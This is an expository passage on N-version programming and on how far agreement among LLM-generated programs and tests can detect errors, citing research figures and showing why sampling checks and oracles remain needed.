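Comparing outputs can also flag a fault where there is none, because computers store most fractions only approximately. In the usual double-precision format, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Either total is accurate enough for almost any purpose. But if the program must sound an alarm when the total exceeds 0.6, a version that adds in the first order will sound it and a version that adds in the second will not, and their outputs may differ completely from then on.

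Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when versions base decisions on such calculations, nothing can guarantee that they will make the same decision. Rounding only changes which values cause disagreement. If both versions round to one decimal place, they will agree about totals near 0.6, but a total near 0.65 may become 0.6 in one version and 0.7 in the other.

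Some problems also have more than one right answer, so correct versions can disagree. A route planner, for instance, may find two routes of equal length. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum considers the lack of ways to handle multiple correct results one of the main limits on the practical use of N-version programming. False alarms waste engineers' time during testing and can shut down a working system in service, as when harmless timing differences disconnected the flight computers on China Airlines 202.

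### Measuring disagreement among generated programs

A language model can write many programs for one task, so researchers can measure how often its programs disagree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs, generated separately, give different outputs on a random input. Its error is the probability that one of its programs gives a wrong output. If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the chance for a single program. Therefore

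incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If pairs of programs disagree on 12 per cent of inputs, their average error rate is at least 6 per cent. The disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the error rate, because a model that always makes the same mistake produces programs that never disagree.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran these programs on about 1,000 inputs. If the programs for a task made errors, the researchers counted any disagreement among them as detecting an error.

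| Collection | Tasks with errors that showed disagreement | Average error, all tasks | Average error where no disagreement appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 69% | 30% | 19% |
| HumanEval | 66% | 11% | 5% |

On MBPP, almost one output in five was wrong even when the comparison found no disagreement. Some of these outputs may have been reasonable, since a task description can be ambiguous and a reference program can contain faults. But a user who has only the description would face the same ambiguity.

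Valentin and colleagues state that their method never produces false positives. This follows from their assumption that every input has exactly one correct output. That assumption would not hold for a program that makes decisions near a threshold or chooses between equally good routes.

Generating more programs raised the detection rate. For GPT-4o on MBPP, it was 40 per cent with two programs, 72 per cent with ten and 81 per cent with fifty. However, the rate can rise without the method detecting more consistent mistakes. Suppose that for each of 20 tasks, a model makes the same mistake in every program, and that for 80 other tasks, it makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its programs. With ten programs per task, about 32 of the 80 tasks will include a faulty program, so comparison will detect 32 of the 52 tasks with errors, or 62 per cent. With fifty programs, it will detect about 74 of 94,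 or 79 per cent, but it still misses the 20 tasks with consistent mistakes. Raising the temperature also increased the detection rate, and may have had a similar effect by adding unusual mistakes that are easy to detect.

Disagreement worked better for comparing models. Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement, and again by how many showed errors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. The models ranged from small ones to the leading systems of mid-2025, so many of the differences between them were probably large. A model that repeats its mistakes more consistently than the others would still rank too high.

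### Choosing among candidates

Agreement can also help an engineer choose one program from many. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) treats it as a "pseudo-oracle" that suggests which candidates are likely to be correct. This assumes, as *UCoder* (2025) puts it, that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". If wrong programs fail in different ways, the largest group of programs that agree should be the correct one.

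The method can work even if the assumption is not strictly true. Sixteen of the agents' 48 launch interceptor programs failed on the same 419 inputs, but 27 never failed, so the largest group was still correct. The method fails when a shared mistake is more common than the right answer.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested agreement between different models by having four of them write a program for each of 164 Python problems, then comparing the programs on about 25 inputs per problem. Where all four programs behaved identically, the chosen program was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent where they differed. An engineer with limited time should therefore check the problems with disagreements first. But these percentages imply that 15 of the chosen programs were wrong, and that all four programs had behaved identically in 7 of those 15 cases. Agreement was also only slightly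 better evidence than knowing that the best model had written the program, since that model was right on 93 per cent of all the problems.

Programs may agree during a test only because the test omits the inputs on which they would differ. *NoTB* (2026) measured this effect on circuit designs written by several models. When the researchers used model-generated tests to decide which designs matched, and accepted those on which at least four models agreed, 43 to 84 per cent of the accepted designs were correct, depending on which model wrote the tests. When they used formal proofs of equivalence instead, 94.7 per cent were correct. A proof covers inputs that no test tried, so it removes most of the accidental agreement, but it does not remove agreement caused by shared mistakes.

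### Models that test their own code

If the same model writes a program and its tests, the program may pass because both contain the same mistake. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept ones whose faults were fairly hard to detect. They then asked the models to write tests and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

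A model detected about 14 per cent of the faults when it wrote tests after the faulty program in the same conversation, compared with 25 per cent when it started a fresh conversation with only the task description. Adding the faulty code to the description in a fresh conversation lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests produced more tests but did not remove the disadvantage.

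The tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. This is probably because models that had seen the code often tried an input that made it fail but recorded the wrong output as the expected one. Hiding the code reduces this copying but can't correct a misunderstanding of the description, and even with the code hidden, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults. No model wrote tests for another model's code, so the experiment doesn't show how much a different tester would help.

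*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also suggests that the expected answers are a major weakness. It gave models inputs known to trigger faults and a description of the intended behaviour, but the resulting tests detected at most about 30 per cent of the faults.

Tests can also miss faults because their inputs are poorly chosen. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and submitted them to the contest website LeetCode. LeetCode rejected 20 per cent of the programs for medium problems and 40 per cent of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected answers from correct programs, so its tests most likely missed these faults because they lacked the right inputs.

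Ma and colleagues also found that models' programs did much better on tests the models wrote themselves than on official contest tests. They attribute this to blind spots that a model's programs and tests share. But they also report that tests based on model-generated data miss more faults in human code than in model code. A model's tests may therefore be weak in general, as well as likely to miss the kinds of faults the model tends to make.

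Engineers can filter out bad tests by checking them against several candidate programs, as *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) does. This method also relies on agreement, so if most of the candidates share a mistake, the filter may keep a test that expects the wrong answer and discard one that expects the right answer. Replacing tests with a formal condition on the output does not rule out shared errors either. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a program and a separately generated condition contain the same error.

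### Checking the agreed answers

To certify a program because it agrees with other versions, an engineer would have to know how often agreed answers are wrong. The engineer can estimate this by checking a random sample of the agreed answers, but not by back-to-back testing. If all the answers in a sample of 300 are right, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of agreed answers are wrong, provided the inputs resemble those in real use.

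A person might manage 300 checks. Lowering the limit to one wrong answer in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Nobody can do that many by hand, so the engineer needs an oracle for software that has to be this reliable.
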